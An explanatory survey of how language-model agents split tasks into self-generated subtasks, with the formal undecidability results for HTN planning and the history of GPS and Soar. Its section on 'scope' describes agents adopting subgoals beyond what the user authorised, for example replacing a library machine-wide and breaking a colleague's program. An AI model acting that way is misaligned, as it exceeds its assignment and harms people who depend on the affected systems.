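# Self-directed task decomposition in AI systems and its limits

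## How an agent turns an obstacle into new subtasks

Task decomposition means replacing a task with smaller tasks that together achieve it. Programs have done this since the early years of artificial intelligence, often using methods that engineers wrote in advance. Agents built on large language models write many of the smaller tasks themselves as they work, and change the list when something goes wrong. For example, an agent that cannot open a file may search the web for the file's format, learn that it needs a particular program, and add installing that program as a new subtask. The agent derives this subtask from its original task and what it has learned, without anyone assigning it.

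An agent that turns one obstacle into subtasks can try to do the same at the next. This loop has no built-in last round, since the answer to one question can expose another gap. Many branches still end because they reach a step the agent can carry out directly. Others end when the agent makes an error it does not notice, exhausts its budget, or reaches a limit that a designer set. A separate problem is that a subgoal the agent adds on its own may serve the task and still go beyond what the user meant to assign.

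### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that carries out a task by choosing actions in repeated steps. Today it usually consists of a language model connected to tools such as a web search or a command line. The *harness* is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its notes and sets its limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to supply a loop, tools, management of the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys it, such as a step limit or an outside check of the result. Without such a control, a model that sets its own subtasks would also decide alone when they are finished.

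A *subgoal* is a goal that an agent adopts because it helps to reach another goal, and a *subtask* is the work that achieves it. The assigned task, its subgoals and their subgoals form a *goal tree*. Each branch ends at a *primitive step*, which the agent can carry out without splitting it further. Which steps are primitive depends on the agent and its tools. For example, an agent that has the right converter can convert a file with a single command, while an agent without one needs several steps.

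An *obstacle* is a point where the agent has no step it can take, or its chosen step fails. Many obstacles come from a *knowledge gap*, a fact or method that the agent needs for the task but lacks, whether or not it notices. To close the gap, the agent takes an *information-gathering action*: it runs a search, tries something to see what happens, or asks a person.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to chart a town's yearly rainfall. The agent plans to get the records, add up the rainfall for each year and draw the chart. It downloads the weather station's data file from the town's website.

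The loop starts with an *attempt*. The agent tries to open the file as a table, which it took to be a primitive step, and the command fails. This failure is the *obstacle*, and the error message makes it easy to notice. If the file had opened without an error but listed rainfall in inches where the agent assumed millimetres, the agent would have had a knowledge gap but no obstacle. It would have drawn a wrong chart without entering the loop.

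The next step is *diagnosis*. The file may be damaged, the download may be incomplete, or the agent's software may be unable to read the format, and each explanation leads to a different search. Detecting a failure and explaining it are separate abilities. In one experiment in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a classical planner (a program that searches for a sequence of known actions leading to a goal) correctly reported that a kitchen task had no solution. A language model then found that the list of actions lacked a way to switch on the microwave, and produced a complete plan that included the missing action. Some designers explicitly prompt for this kind of diagnosis. The prompts in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) warn the model that the problem may have no solution given the available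 information, and tell it in that case to set a tangible subgoal or infer what is missing.

The rainfall agent decides that the format is probably the problem, so it sends a *query* by searching the web for the file's extension. The *answer* is that an old make of weather logger produces such files and that a free converter turns them into tables. The agent then creates *new subtasks* to get the converter and run it. But the converter stops with an error because it needs an older version of a library (a package of ready-made code) than the one on the machine. The loop then repeats one level down. The agent reads the error, looks up which version the converter needs, and installs that version in a separate folder so that other programs keep the one they have.

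The last step is to *return to the parent task*. In *Spine* (2026), a system for coding agents that perform subtasks inside other subtasks, the agent uses the result of a completed subtask to resume the task that directly contains it. So the agent runs the converter again, opens the table, and continues from the point where the first command failed. If a subtask fails for good, the agent has to choose where to resume. A prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) lets the model choose, after an unsuccessful plan, between starting over completely and continuing from the last action that worked.

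### The goal tree of the rainfall task

The final tree looks like this. Notes in italics mark the subgoals the agent could not have written down at the start.

- Chart the town's yearly rainfall (the assigned task)
  - Get the records
    - Find and download the data file
    - Open the file as a table
      - Identify the file format: *added when the file did not open*
      - Convert the file: *added when the search identified the format*
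        - Obtain the converter: *added when the search identified the format*
        - Install the older library: *added when the converter failed*
        - Run the converter on the file: *added when the search identified the format*
  - Add up the rainfall for each year
  - Draw the chart

Five of the ten subgoals come from the original plan and five from the loop. A cautious agent could have included a general step such as "if the file does not open, find out why". It could not have planned to install the older library, because it did not yet know about the converter that requires it. An agent that knew the logger format from the beginning could have listed all ten subgoals. Which subgoals an agent can plan in advance therefore depends on its knowledge as much as on the task.

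The agent also had options not on the list, such as asking the town for the same figures in a spreadsheet or writing its own reader from a description of the format. The conversion requires both the converter and the library, but a spreadsheet from the town would have made the conversion unnecessary. Computer scientists call a tree with both joint requirements and alternatives an and–or tree. Alternatives can help prevent endless growth because they let the agent drop a branch that keeps getting longer.

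### How a language model runs the loop

A language model produces text, so to act it needs a convention that lets a program pick actions out of that text and feed the results back in. Most agents follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At the time, researchers mostly studied written reasoning and action separately, so a model either reasoned step by step with no access to the world or issued actions without explaining them. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action, and the program returns an observation that the next thought can build on. In the rainfall case, the thought might be that the file probably comes from a logger and that its extension is worth looking up. The action is the search, and the observation is the text of the search result.

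At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which records its observations o and actions a so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) picks the next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, which every later choice depends on, so a new subgoal in this scheme is a sentence that the model has added to its own input.

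Yao and colleagues tested the pattern on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, their best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the test games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that included actions but no thoughts. Without thoughts, the model failed to split goals correctly into subgoals or lost track of the state of the game. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly better than acting alone (27.4% correct against 25.7%), and written reasoning without search did a little better than both, at 29.4%.

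The failures on HotpotQA are more relevant to endless loops. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of ReAct's wrong answers by hand and found that in 23% of them, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, which included runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. An agent repeating itself this way adds no subgoals and makes no progress, but nothing in the loop stops it. Yao and colleagues set a limit of seven steps because they had found that more steps did not improve the results. One version of the system fell back on reasoning without search when it reached that limit.

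Researchers disagree about what the ALFWorld scores mean. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the model's performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. If so, the 2022 experiment does not show that writing subgoals down helped the model reach them.

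The format remained in use after the dispute. Of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine run a plain loop of action and observation, and a tenth uses an event-driven variant. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. It sends the list of messages to the model, executes the commands that come back, appends their output to the list, and repeats this until the model ends the run or the program reaches a limit. The code contains no goal tree. An observer can draw one from the messages, but the program treats a subtask such as "install the older library" like any other text.

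More elaborate designs make planning a separate function. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of agents based on language models, distinguishes proactive decomposition, which produces the whole plan before the first action, from progressive decomposition, which extends the plan as observations come in. The rainfall agent started with proactive decomposition and had to switch to progressive. In the survey's formal model, a planning function takes the goal, the current reasoning and the retrieved context, and returns a sequence of actions. The plan can change at every step while the goal stays the same. The constant goal is an idealisation, because a language model reads its assigned goal from the same context as everything else, and the goal can be lost from that context.

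### Where the goal tree is kept

The simplest place to keep the tree is the *context window*, the text that a language model can take into account at once. Mini-SWE-Agent keeps everything there as the list of messages grows. On long tasks the window fills up, so seven of the eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues use *compaction*, in which a language model replaces the older messages with a summary. If the summary kept the library problem but dropped the chart, the agent would have a subgoal but no parent goal to return to. Mistral Vibe, one of the seven, guards against this by putting the user's earlier messages back into the context next to the summary.

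An agent can also keep its subtasks in notes outside the context window. One prompt in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the model a to-do list, which the harness displays before every turn, with the instruction to "add new tasks as you discover them". The designers thus explicitly asked for the tree of subtasks to grow. *StateAct* (2026), a system that operates a computer through its programs and screen, also stores a checklist outside the message history and inserts it again at each turn. A flat list records which items are open, but not which other item each one serves unless the model spells that out.

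Notes affect what an agent does only when they reach the model. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes information in the active context window from information the agent could reach through its tools. A subgoal in a file that the agent never reopens remains in the second category. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a related problem in a post on harnesses for long-running work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared what it judged to be its context limit, and compaction was not enough to prevent this. The engineer instead started a fresh session with a handoff file containing the state of the work and the next steps, so the new session depended on that file for its goals. The engineer could drop these resets with the later Claude Opus 4.5.

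The harness can also hold part of the tree. In Mistral Vibe, the main agent can hand a subtask to a *sub-agent*, which has its own message history, and the main agent waits until the sub-agent has finished. Ordinary program code then handles the return to the parent task, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores which sub-agent belongs to which parent. These records cover only the subtasks that an agent hands over, while the subgoals that each agent forms within its own context remain text.

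### Three meanings of "indefinitely"

The claim that an agent could extend its goals indefinitely can refer to depth, duration or scope, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Depth* is the number of levels in the goal tree. The rainfall tree goes four levels below the assigned task, and it would go deeper if the older library needed an older compiler. Designers allow different depths when agents delegate to other agents. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes permits one level of sub-agents by default, OpenCode switches nested sub-agents off by default and sets no limit once a user switches them on, and the sub-agent extension for Pi has no depth counter. These settings apply only to nested agents. A single agent can also nest subgoals in its own context, so a limit of one level of sub-agents does not limit the goal tree to one level. Experiments on recursion depth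 can test whether deeper splitting helps.

*Duration* is how long the agent keeps working, measured in time or steps. It does not require depth, since an agent that retries a download from a dead server every minute can run for a year on a single subgoal. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, stops after five identical tool calls and has a default limit of 100 turns per session, while Pi continues until the model stops calling tools. *InfiAgent* (2026), which has "infinite-horizon" in its full title, aims at duration in this sense. It keeps the state of the task in files and, at each step, rebuilds a context of bounded size from those files and a short window of recent actions, such as the last ten. This keeps the context window from overflowing, which removes one obstacle to very long runs, but it does not ensure that the agent makes progress.

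*Scope* concerns subgoals that go beyond what the user assigned. These can appear in a shallow tree after a few minutes. Replacing the library for the whole machine would have helped the rainfall agent make its chart, but it might have broken a colleague's program. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a harness for long everyday tasks, keeps the original request in view and requires every subtask to serve it. That helps against drift, but it would still allow the machine-wide replacement, because a subtask can serve the request and still do something the user never authorised. A designer may also want the scope to grow. The Anthropic engineer told a planning agent to be ambitious and gave it a one-sentence request for a retro game maker with four named features. The planner returned a specification with 16 features, including sound effects, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links. Without the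 planner, the coding agent built a less complete application.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can settle whether a method of splitting tasks always terminates for a precisely defined class of tasks, but it applies to the formal model and doesn't show how often a real agent gets into the endless cases. Planners with explicit goals are easier to inspect than language models because they store their goals as data, so a researcher can count the goals and see why each one arose. These planners range from the means-ends analysis of the 1950s, which picks actions that reduce the difference between the present state and the goal, to Soar, an architecture that opens a subgoal whenever it reaches an impasse. However, engineers supplied most of these planners' knowledge of possible actions, so conclusions about language models follow only by analogy.

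Controlled experiments on language models change one feature of the agent, such as how deeply it may split a task, and compare the results. They are the best source on causes, but mostly for tasks short enough to repeat many times and score automatically. The dispute over ReAct shows that the comparison also has to isolate the right feature. Measurements of long tasks give a better idea of how far current agents get, but a success rate on tasks of a given length is evidence about duration, not about how deep the goal tree was or whether the agent stayed within its assignment. Much of the evidence on whether agents stay within their assignments comes from case reports. One well-documented case proves that an agent can set itself a subgoal that nobody intended, but it does not show how often this happens, and the companies that publish such reports choose which cases to publish.

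## What can be proved about task decomposition without a fixed depth

Proofs about task splitting need an exact definition of what a task is and how a program may split it. Researchers in automated planning supplied one for *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, in which a program keeps replacing tasks with smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. Their central result is that no program can correctly determine for every HTN problem whether it has a solution. Several restrictions on how tasks may split make this possible. More recently, researchers have proved related theorems about language models that call themselves to solve subtasks.

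### Tasks, methods and solutions

In *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, Tang and Bercher (2026) start from a finite list of facts. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. A *primitive task* has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which add facts to the state or delete them. In the rainfall example, running the converter requires "converter installed" and "library installed", and adds "table exists". A *compound task*, such as "open the file as a table", cannot run directly, so the planner has to replace it.

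A *method* (c, tn) is a rule that replaces the compound task c with a *task network* tn. A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α), where T is a finite set of labels, ≺ is a partial order that fixes which tasks must come before which others, and α gives each label the name of a task. The same task can therefore occur twice under different labels. If a network leaves two tasks unordered, the planner can *interleave* them, for example by alternating between the steps of a download and an installation. The new tasks take c's place in the order, so whatever had to come before c must now come before all of them.

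An HTN problem consists of the available actions and methods, an initial task network, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A solution is a network of primitive tasks that the planner can derive from the initial network by applying methods. The tasks must also be able to run in some permitted order that ends in a state where the goal facts are true.

Classical planning has no methods, and any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a plan. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) illustrates how HTN planning differs with the example of a traveller who wants to be in New York and has no driving licence. A classical planner may add learning to drive as a subgoal. HTN methods can exclude this by permitting driving only for travellers who already have a licence. Methods therefore restrict which plans are allowed, as well as helping the planner to find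 one.

They do not limit its depth. As Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) point out in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, a compound task may decompose into itself, either directly or through a series of other tasks. Take the compound task "get the program running", with two methods:

- Get the program running → start the program
- Get the program running → install a missing library, then get the program running

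If a planner uses the second method n times and then the first method once, it gets n installations followed by one start. These two short methods therefore describe infinitely many task networks, with no maximum number of levels.

### Why no program can decide every case

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that it is undecidable in general whether a hierarchical task network (HTN) planning problem has a plan, even when each method produces at most two tasks in a fixed order. Their proof translates an older undecidable problem about grammars into HTN planning.

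A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for producing strings by replacing symbols. For example, the rules S → aSb and S → ab produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. These grammars correspond closely to HTN methods. The symbols still to be replaced are compound tasks, the letters are primitive tasks, and the rules are methods. Computer scientists had already proved that no program can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether both can produce the same string.

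The remaining step is to make a planner compare two strings. In the compact version by Tang and Bercher, each letter has two primitive tasks. For the letter a, the task *on-a* requires the fact "done", deletes it and adds "echo-a". The task *off-a* requires "echo-a", deletes it and adds "done" again. The letters of one grammar become *on* tasks and those of the other become *off* tasks. The initial network contains the starting symbols of both grammars as two unordered compound tasks, and "done" is both the initial state and the goal.

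After *on-a*, only *off-a* can run, so an executable plan must alternate between the two grammars and match them letter by letter. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, by Geier and Bercher, compares this to the teeth of a zipper. Suppose one grammar produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, while the other produces ab, abb, abbb and so on. Their only common string is ab, and the plan is *on-a*, *off-a*, *on-b*, *off-b*. If the second grammar produced only strings of b's, no plan would exist. These cases are easy to decide, but no program can decide for every pair of grammars whether they share a string, so no program can decide for every HTN problem whether it has a plan.

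With two letters, this planner can reach only three states: "done", "echo-a" and "echo-b". Erol and colleagues note that undecidability may seem surprising when the number of states is finite. In classical planning, a plan that visits the same state twice can be shortened by cutting the steps between the visits, so a planner can ignore repeated states and search a finite space. In the grammar problem, the goal is already true at the start, so a classical planner would return an empty plan. The HTN planner still has to carry out its two compound tasks, and it may have to pass through "done" many times to do so. Its list of outstanding tasks can grow without limit.

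The problem is still *semi-decidable*. A planner can check every network it can derive with one method application, then with two, and so on. This search finds a plan in finite time if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, and the failures so far may not show whether it is about to succeed. A designer can stop the search after a fixed number of method applications, but a failure then means only that there is no plan within that limit. A program cannot calculate a safe limit from the description of each problem, because searching up to that limit would then decide every case.

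These results also cover planners whose methods contain tests. In the SHOP family, a method can have its own preconditions. *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) translates these preconditions into standard HTN planning, so the existing complexity results apply.

### Restrictions that restore decidability

Even when a restriction makes the question decidable, answering it can take a great deal of time or memory. The table gives the worst-case requirements for problems without variables, mostly from Alford and colleagues. PSPACE means that memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem description. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential growth in time and memory, respectively. NEXPTIME allows exponential time for an idealised program that always guesses correctly when it has a choice. "Complete" means that the problems are as hard as any in that class.

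| Type of problem | What it requires or allows | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| General HTN planning | Any methods | Semi-decidable |
| Acyclic | No task can lead back to itself | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Totally ordered | Every network puts its tasks in a single sequence | EXPTIME-complete |
| Regular | Each network has at most one compound task, which comes last | PSPACE-complete |
| Tail-recursive | A task can lead back to itself only through the last task of a method | EXPSPACE-complete |
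| One compound task | Each network has at most one compound task, in any position | Ackermann-complete |
| Task insertion | The planner may add actions that no method produced | At most EXPSPACE |

The Ackermann entry is a 2024 result by Dekker and Behnke, which Zhang and Bercher report in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials, so although the problem is decidable, its hardest cases can't be solved in practice.

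In acyclic problems, every task has a level, and methods produce only tasks of lower levels. This bounds the depth of the goal tree, but the tree can still be enormous. Alford and colleagues describe a chain of tasks in which each task decomposes into two copies of the next. Thirty levels of this chain produce 2³⁰ primitive tasks, more than a billion.

If tasks are totally ordered, a planner can decide whether a plan exists without any limit on depth. Since tasks run one after another, the planner can record in a finite table which final states each compound task can reach from each starting state, and reuse the entries whenever a task recurs. In regular problems, the list of outstanding tasks stays short because the planner must carry out all the other tasks in a network before it expands the only compound task. The two methods for "get the program running" have this form. Tail-recursive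 problems allow more compound tasks, but all except the last must belong to a strictly lower level.

Task insertion restores decidability by letting the planner add actions without deriving them from a method. When a compound task reappears further down its own branch of the goal tree, Geier and Bercher cut out the part of the branch between the two occurrences. This may remove actions that the plan needs, but the planner can insert them again directly. A short decomposition therefore always suffices. A language model agent resembles this variant more than strict HTN planning, since it can add steps that nobody wrote into a method. But the proof relies on a finite stock of facts and actions, which an agent that searches the web does not have.

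Tang and Bercher examined how far researchers can relax these restrictions. Regular problems stay in PSPACE if the compound task comes first instead of last, or between two groups of primitive tasks. They also stay in PSPACE if the methods are regular and the initial network is arbitrary. However, the problem becomes undecidable if the initial network is arbitrary and the methods can place the compound task between primitive tasks. This holds even with only two compound tasks in the initial network, because each can build a string from both ends, and interleaving compares the strings. Tang and Bercher also found that the 1994 paper defines "regular" more broadly in its text than in its table, and that later researchers had adopted the narrower version.

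A similarly small change to tail recursion makes plan existence undecidable if a method may contain one more primitive task after the recursive one. Agents often have work of this form, such as creating a temporary folder, solving a subproblem and then deleting the folder. A single task of this kind remains manageable when it runs alone. The undecidability comes from several unfinished tasks that can interact while they expand.

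### When each answer introduces a new object

An agent that only has to reach a goal state can use the classical rule of dropping any branch that repeats a subgoal. Suppose a catalogue lists exactly three libraries, where A requires only B, B requires only C, and C requires only A. The agent's subgoals are then to install A, B, C and A again. It can abandon the branch at the fourth subgoal, because a plan that installs A on the way to installing A contains a shorter plan. With three libraries, every chain must end or repeat by the fourth subgoal.

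Without the catalogue, the agent learns of each library only when an error message names it. L₁ needs L₂, L₂ needs L₃, and so on, and each library is new to the agent. No subgoal repeats, so cycle detection never stops the branch. The chain might end at the next library or continue forever, and the agent cannot tell which from the libraries it has seen.

Planning researchers can describe such a chain with a *function symbol*, which builds new objects from old ones. If dep(x) is the library that x depends on, then dep(L), dep(dep(L)) and so on are infinitely many objects with a finite description. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) proved that function symbols make classical planning undecidable in general, even when actions never delete a fact and have at most one precondition each. *Explainable Planning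 for Hybrid Systems* (2026) attributes this to the state space becoming infinite.

A search can end even when there are infinitely many possible objects, if some measure of the task keeps falling. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian found that planning remains decidable for certain problems in which preconditions always lie on a lower level than the effects they support, if the goal starts from a bounded level. For example, if every library depended only on libraries with lower release numbers, a chain starting at release 40 could have at most 40 members, and the agent could be sure that the chain ended without having a complete catalogue.

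Another approach limits how many objects the agent tracks at once. Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Object Creation*, let actions create and remove objects. Plan existence is semi-decidable in their model, but it becomes decidable if the number of objects in any one state is bounded, even though the state space remains infinite. Calvanese, Montali and colleagues (2016) obtained a similar result in *Plan Synthesis for Knowledge and Action Bases*, where each state is a knowledge base and actions can bring in new objects from an infinite supply. They use a finite-state abstraction that treats two states as the same if they differ only in the names of their objects.

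Nested subgoals make such a bound hard to maintain. An agent that follows a series of redirected web addresses can forget each address once it has the next one, but an agent with a chain of missing libraries has to remember all of them, because it must return to L₃, L₂ and L₁ after installing L₄. Never forgetting anything does not make the problem decidable either, since Corrêa proved in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* that it remains undecidable when actions can only add facts.

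Missing knowledge also complicates planning, because an agent may have to plan to learn something. *Epistemic planning* deals with actions that change what agents know. The proof in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) again builds two strings, this time with actions that extend both inside a model of the agents' knowledge. Soutchanski and Liu (2026) study planning with incomplete knowledge and newly created objects, a combination they believe nobody had explored before. For simplicity, they leave out sensing actions, which tell the agent something about the world. Their model therefore omits a web agent's searches, which are a central part of its work.

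### Language models with external memory

A harness can give a language model storage beyond its context window. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this is enough for universal computation. He connected an existing language model to a memory that it could read and write. Without changing the model's weights, he used prompts to make it carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

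Such a system can compute anything that is computable, given unlimited memory and no mistakes. The halting problem therefore applies to it, so no program can decide, for every set of instructions and every input, whether the system will eventually stop. But Schuurmans supplied the instructions, so universality here means only that the system can execute any procedure it is given, not that it can find the right procedure for an unfamiliar task.

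### Constant and unbounded recursion depth

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) ask what a model gains by splitting a problem among several contexts. Their *recursive model* has two special operations. *Call* pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the subtask. *Return* closes the new context and passes its answer to the parent, without the reasoning that led to it. A child context can make its own calls, so the contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

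Let n be the length of the input and S(n) the length of the longest context, which must be at least n. The power of the system then depends on how high the stack may grow:

| Recursion depth | Problems it can solve with contexts of length about S(n) | If S(n) grows polynomially |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Those that take time S(n), and none that need much more than S(n)² | P |
| Constant | Those that need memory S(n) | PSPACE |
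| Unbounded | Those that take time exponential in S(n) | EXPTIME |

Task decomposition with a constant depth can solve no more problems than a single context that the model periodically summarises. Unbounded depth allows it to solve more, on the widely held assumption that PSPACE (the problems solvable with polynomial memory) is smaller than EXPTIME (the problems solvable in exponential time).

Deep recursion helps because a short question can refer to a very long computation. Suppose the model must simulate a computer for a million steps. One call can find the value at a memory position after step t by calling itself on that position and its neighbours after step t − 1. A step number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits, so each context stays small. But the calls may have to go through all the steps. According to Yang and colleagues, the required depth can be exponential, and repeated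 calls can increase the total amount of generated text unless the system stores earlier answers.

They also proved that a more elaborate harness with other models and tools cannot exceed the same bounds, as long as the tools do not perform harder computations. The proof treats every model and tool as a fixed function, so the same query always gets the same answer. If contexts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible prompts, so an endless chain of recursive calls must eventually repeat one. A call whose prompt matches that of a paused ancestor will never return. Cycle detection would therefore catch every endless chain in the basic recursive model.

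A repeated prompt does not prove that an agent will run forever if every call can read and change a shared memory. The same prompt can lead to different actions because a file has changed since the previous call. This is why Schuurmans's system faces the halting problem, while a recursive model with bounded, isolated contexts does not. Most working agents can edit files and consult websites, so their endless runs are also hard to detect.

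The theorems show what some suitable model can do. Yang and colleagues assume a transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, whose weights suit the procedure and whose numerical precision grows with the context, and they set no limit on the total amount of text. Recursion also does not help a call that needs to read a long input, because the part it needs must still fit into its context.

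Mistakes in subtasks can spread to the final answer. If each call were correct 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 calls would be error-free about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 calls about once in 22,000 attempts. Discarding a child call's reasoning keeps its intermediate errors out of the parent's context, but the parent still receives any wrong answer. In experiments with a limited number of iterations, a trained recursive model solved 98% of easy logic puzzles but only 64% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

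### What the proofs leave open about working agents

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of problems, so it does not imply that any particular task runs forever, or that difficult cases are common in office work or programming. The theorem rules out a perfect general test for when to give up, so agents need a budget or a rule of thumb. Either will sometimes end a search that would have succeeded or continue one that could not.

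HTN planners also have the advantage that their methods and the effects of their actions are correct by definition, whereas a language model may propose a subtask that does not help, or misread the result. But an agent can ask the user to relax the assignment, accept a partial result or abandon a compound task. The HTN formalism forbids these moves, each of which can end a branch that an HTN planner would have to keep expanding.

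The proofs also ignore the resources an agent uses to get information. An agent can waste much of its budget checking facts it already has, a problem researchers studied in early planners with explicit goals. Experiments are still needed to test whether a given language model does better when it splits a task more often, because a theorem that deeper recursion can solve more problems does not show this.

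## Planners with explicit goals, from the General Problem Solver to Soar

Researchers built programs that set their own subgoals decades before language models. The goals in these programs can be inspected, which helps distinguish two reasons a goal tree stops growing. The program may run out of actions that its engineers described, or it may run out of time and memory while it still has actions to try.

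### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes a later version in detail. GPS uses *means-ends analysis*: it compares what it has with what it needs, and looks for an action that reduces the difference. Three types of goal create one another:

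- *Transform* one object into another. GPS compares the two objects. If they match, it has achieved the goal. Otherwise it selects a difference and creates a reduce goal.
- *Reduce* a difference. GPS consults a "table of connections", which lists the operators (actions) relevant to each kind of difference. It picks one that it has not tried and creates an apply goal.
- *Apply* an operator. If the object meets the operator's conditions, GPS applies it and gets a new object. Otherwise it creates a goal to change the object until it fits.

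In the rainfall task, the difference would be the file format, the relevant operator would be the converter, and supplying the converter's missing library would become a subgoal.

Newell's sample problem is to turn the logical expression "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, reproduces part of a GPS trace for this problem. GPS first swaps the two sides of the "and". The left side is now "if not P, then Q", but the target has an "or" there. GPS tries a rule that does not fit this expression and creates Goal 9 to remove the mismatch. It then rejects Goal 9 as "No easier than Goal 6", an earlier goal it was still working on. Another rule turns the left side into "P or Q", a final swap gives "Q or P", and at Goal 16 the expression matches the target.

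GPS therefore had a stopping rule for its own subgoals. If every new goal must be easier than the one it serves, and there are finitely many levels of difficulty, a chain of subgoals has to end. The same rule can prevent GPS from finding a solution that requires a harder intermediate step.

Memory also limited GPS. According to Newell, each goal took up about 100 to 150 words of computer memory, and the program had at most 16,000 words of working space. That space could hold roughly 107 to 160 goals if nothing else used it, although GPS could move goals to auxiliary storage.

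The core of GPS referred only to abstract "objects" and "operators". For each type of problem, a programmer had to add a *task environment* containing the operators, the possible differences and their order of difficulty, the table of connections, and routines for comparing objects. GPS-2-2 had two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a boat has to ferry people safely across a river. The core took up 4,700 words of memory and the logic environment another 2,100. GPS could produce goal trees that no programmer had written, but it built them from the differences and operators in the task environment.

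### Subgoals that undo each other

Means-ends analysis can go wrong when a program treats its subgoals as separate problems. Gerald Sussman described the standard example in his doctoral research in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B start on the table, with block C on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

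Suppose the planner splits the goal into "A on B" and "B on C", and starts with "A on B":

| Move | A on B? | B on C? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put C on the table | No | No |
| 2. Put A on B | Yes | No |
| 3. Put A on the table, to free B | No | No |
| 4. Put B on C | No | Yes |
| 5. Put A on B again | Yes | Yes |

After four moves the planner has achieved each subgoal once, but only one of them still holds. Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner puts B on C while C is still on A, then has to remove both to reach A. It needs seven moves in total if it keeps restoring subgoals it has undone.

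The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the middle move serves "B on C". A planner that completes one subgoal before starting the next cannot find this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with.

Later planners handle the problem by recording why each step is there. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) uses *causal links*, each connecting a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs it. If a third step could make the fact false in between, the planner can move that step before or after the pair. In the block problem, putting B on C requires B to be clear, and putting A on B would cover it, so A has to go on B later. Moving C to the table requires C to be clear, so C has to move before B goes on it. These two constraints leave only the three-move plan.

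### Impasses and substates in Soar

Newell later worked with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom on Soar, a general architecture for agents that dates from the early 1980s. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) wrote in *Soar* that the architecture's purpose was to provide the foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour. Researchers still use and extend Soar.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains how the current version works. An agent's skills consist of if–then rules that propose, compare and apply operators. An operator may be an internal step, such as adding two numbers, or an external action, such as driving a robot forward. In each cycle, all rules whose conditions hold take effect together and produce preferences among the proposed operators. A fixed procedure then selects one operator. If the preferences do not settle the choice,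 or the agent cannot carry out the operator it has selected, the agent has reached an *impasse*. The Soar manual distinguishes these kinds:

| Impasse | Cause | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an acceptable operator | Proposing one |
| Tie | Several operators remain, and the preferences do not decide between them | Preferring one, excluding the others, or marking them as equally good |
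| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other, for example A over B and B over A | Requiring one operator or excluding the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two different operators, or require and prohibit the same one | Withdrawing all but one of the conflicting preferences |
| Operator no-change | The agent has selected an operator but has no rule that carries it out | Carrying it out through smaller operators, or switching to another operator |

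A small omission can cause an impasse. In a Soar exercise about filling water jugs, deleting the preference that marks the possible actions as equally good leads to a tie at the first decision.

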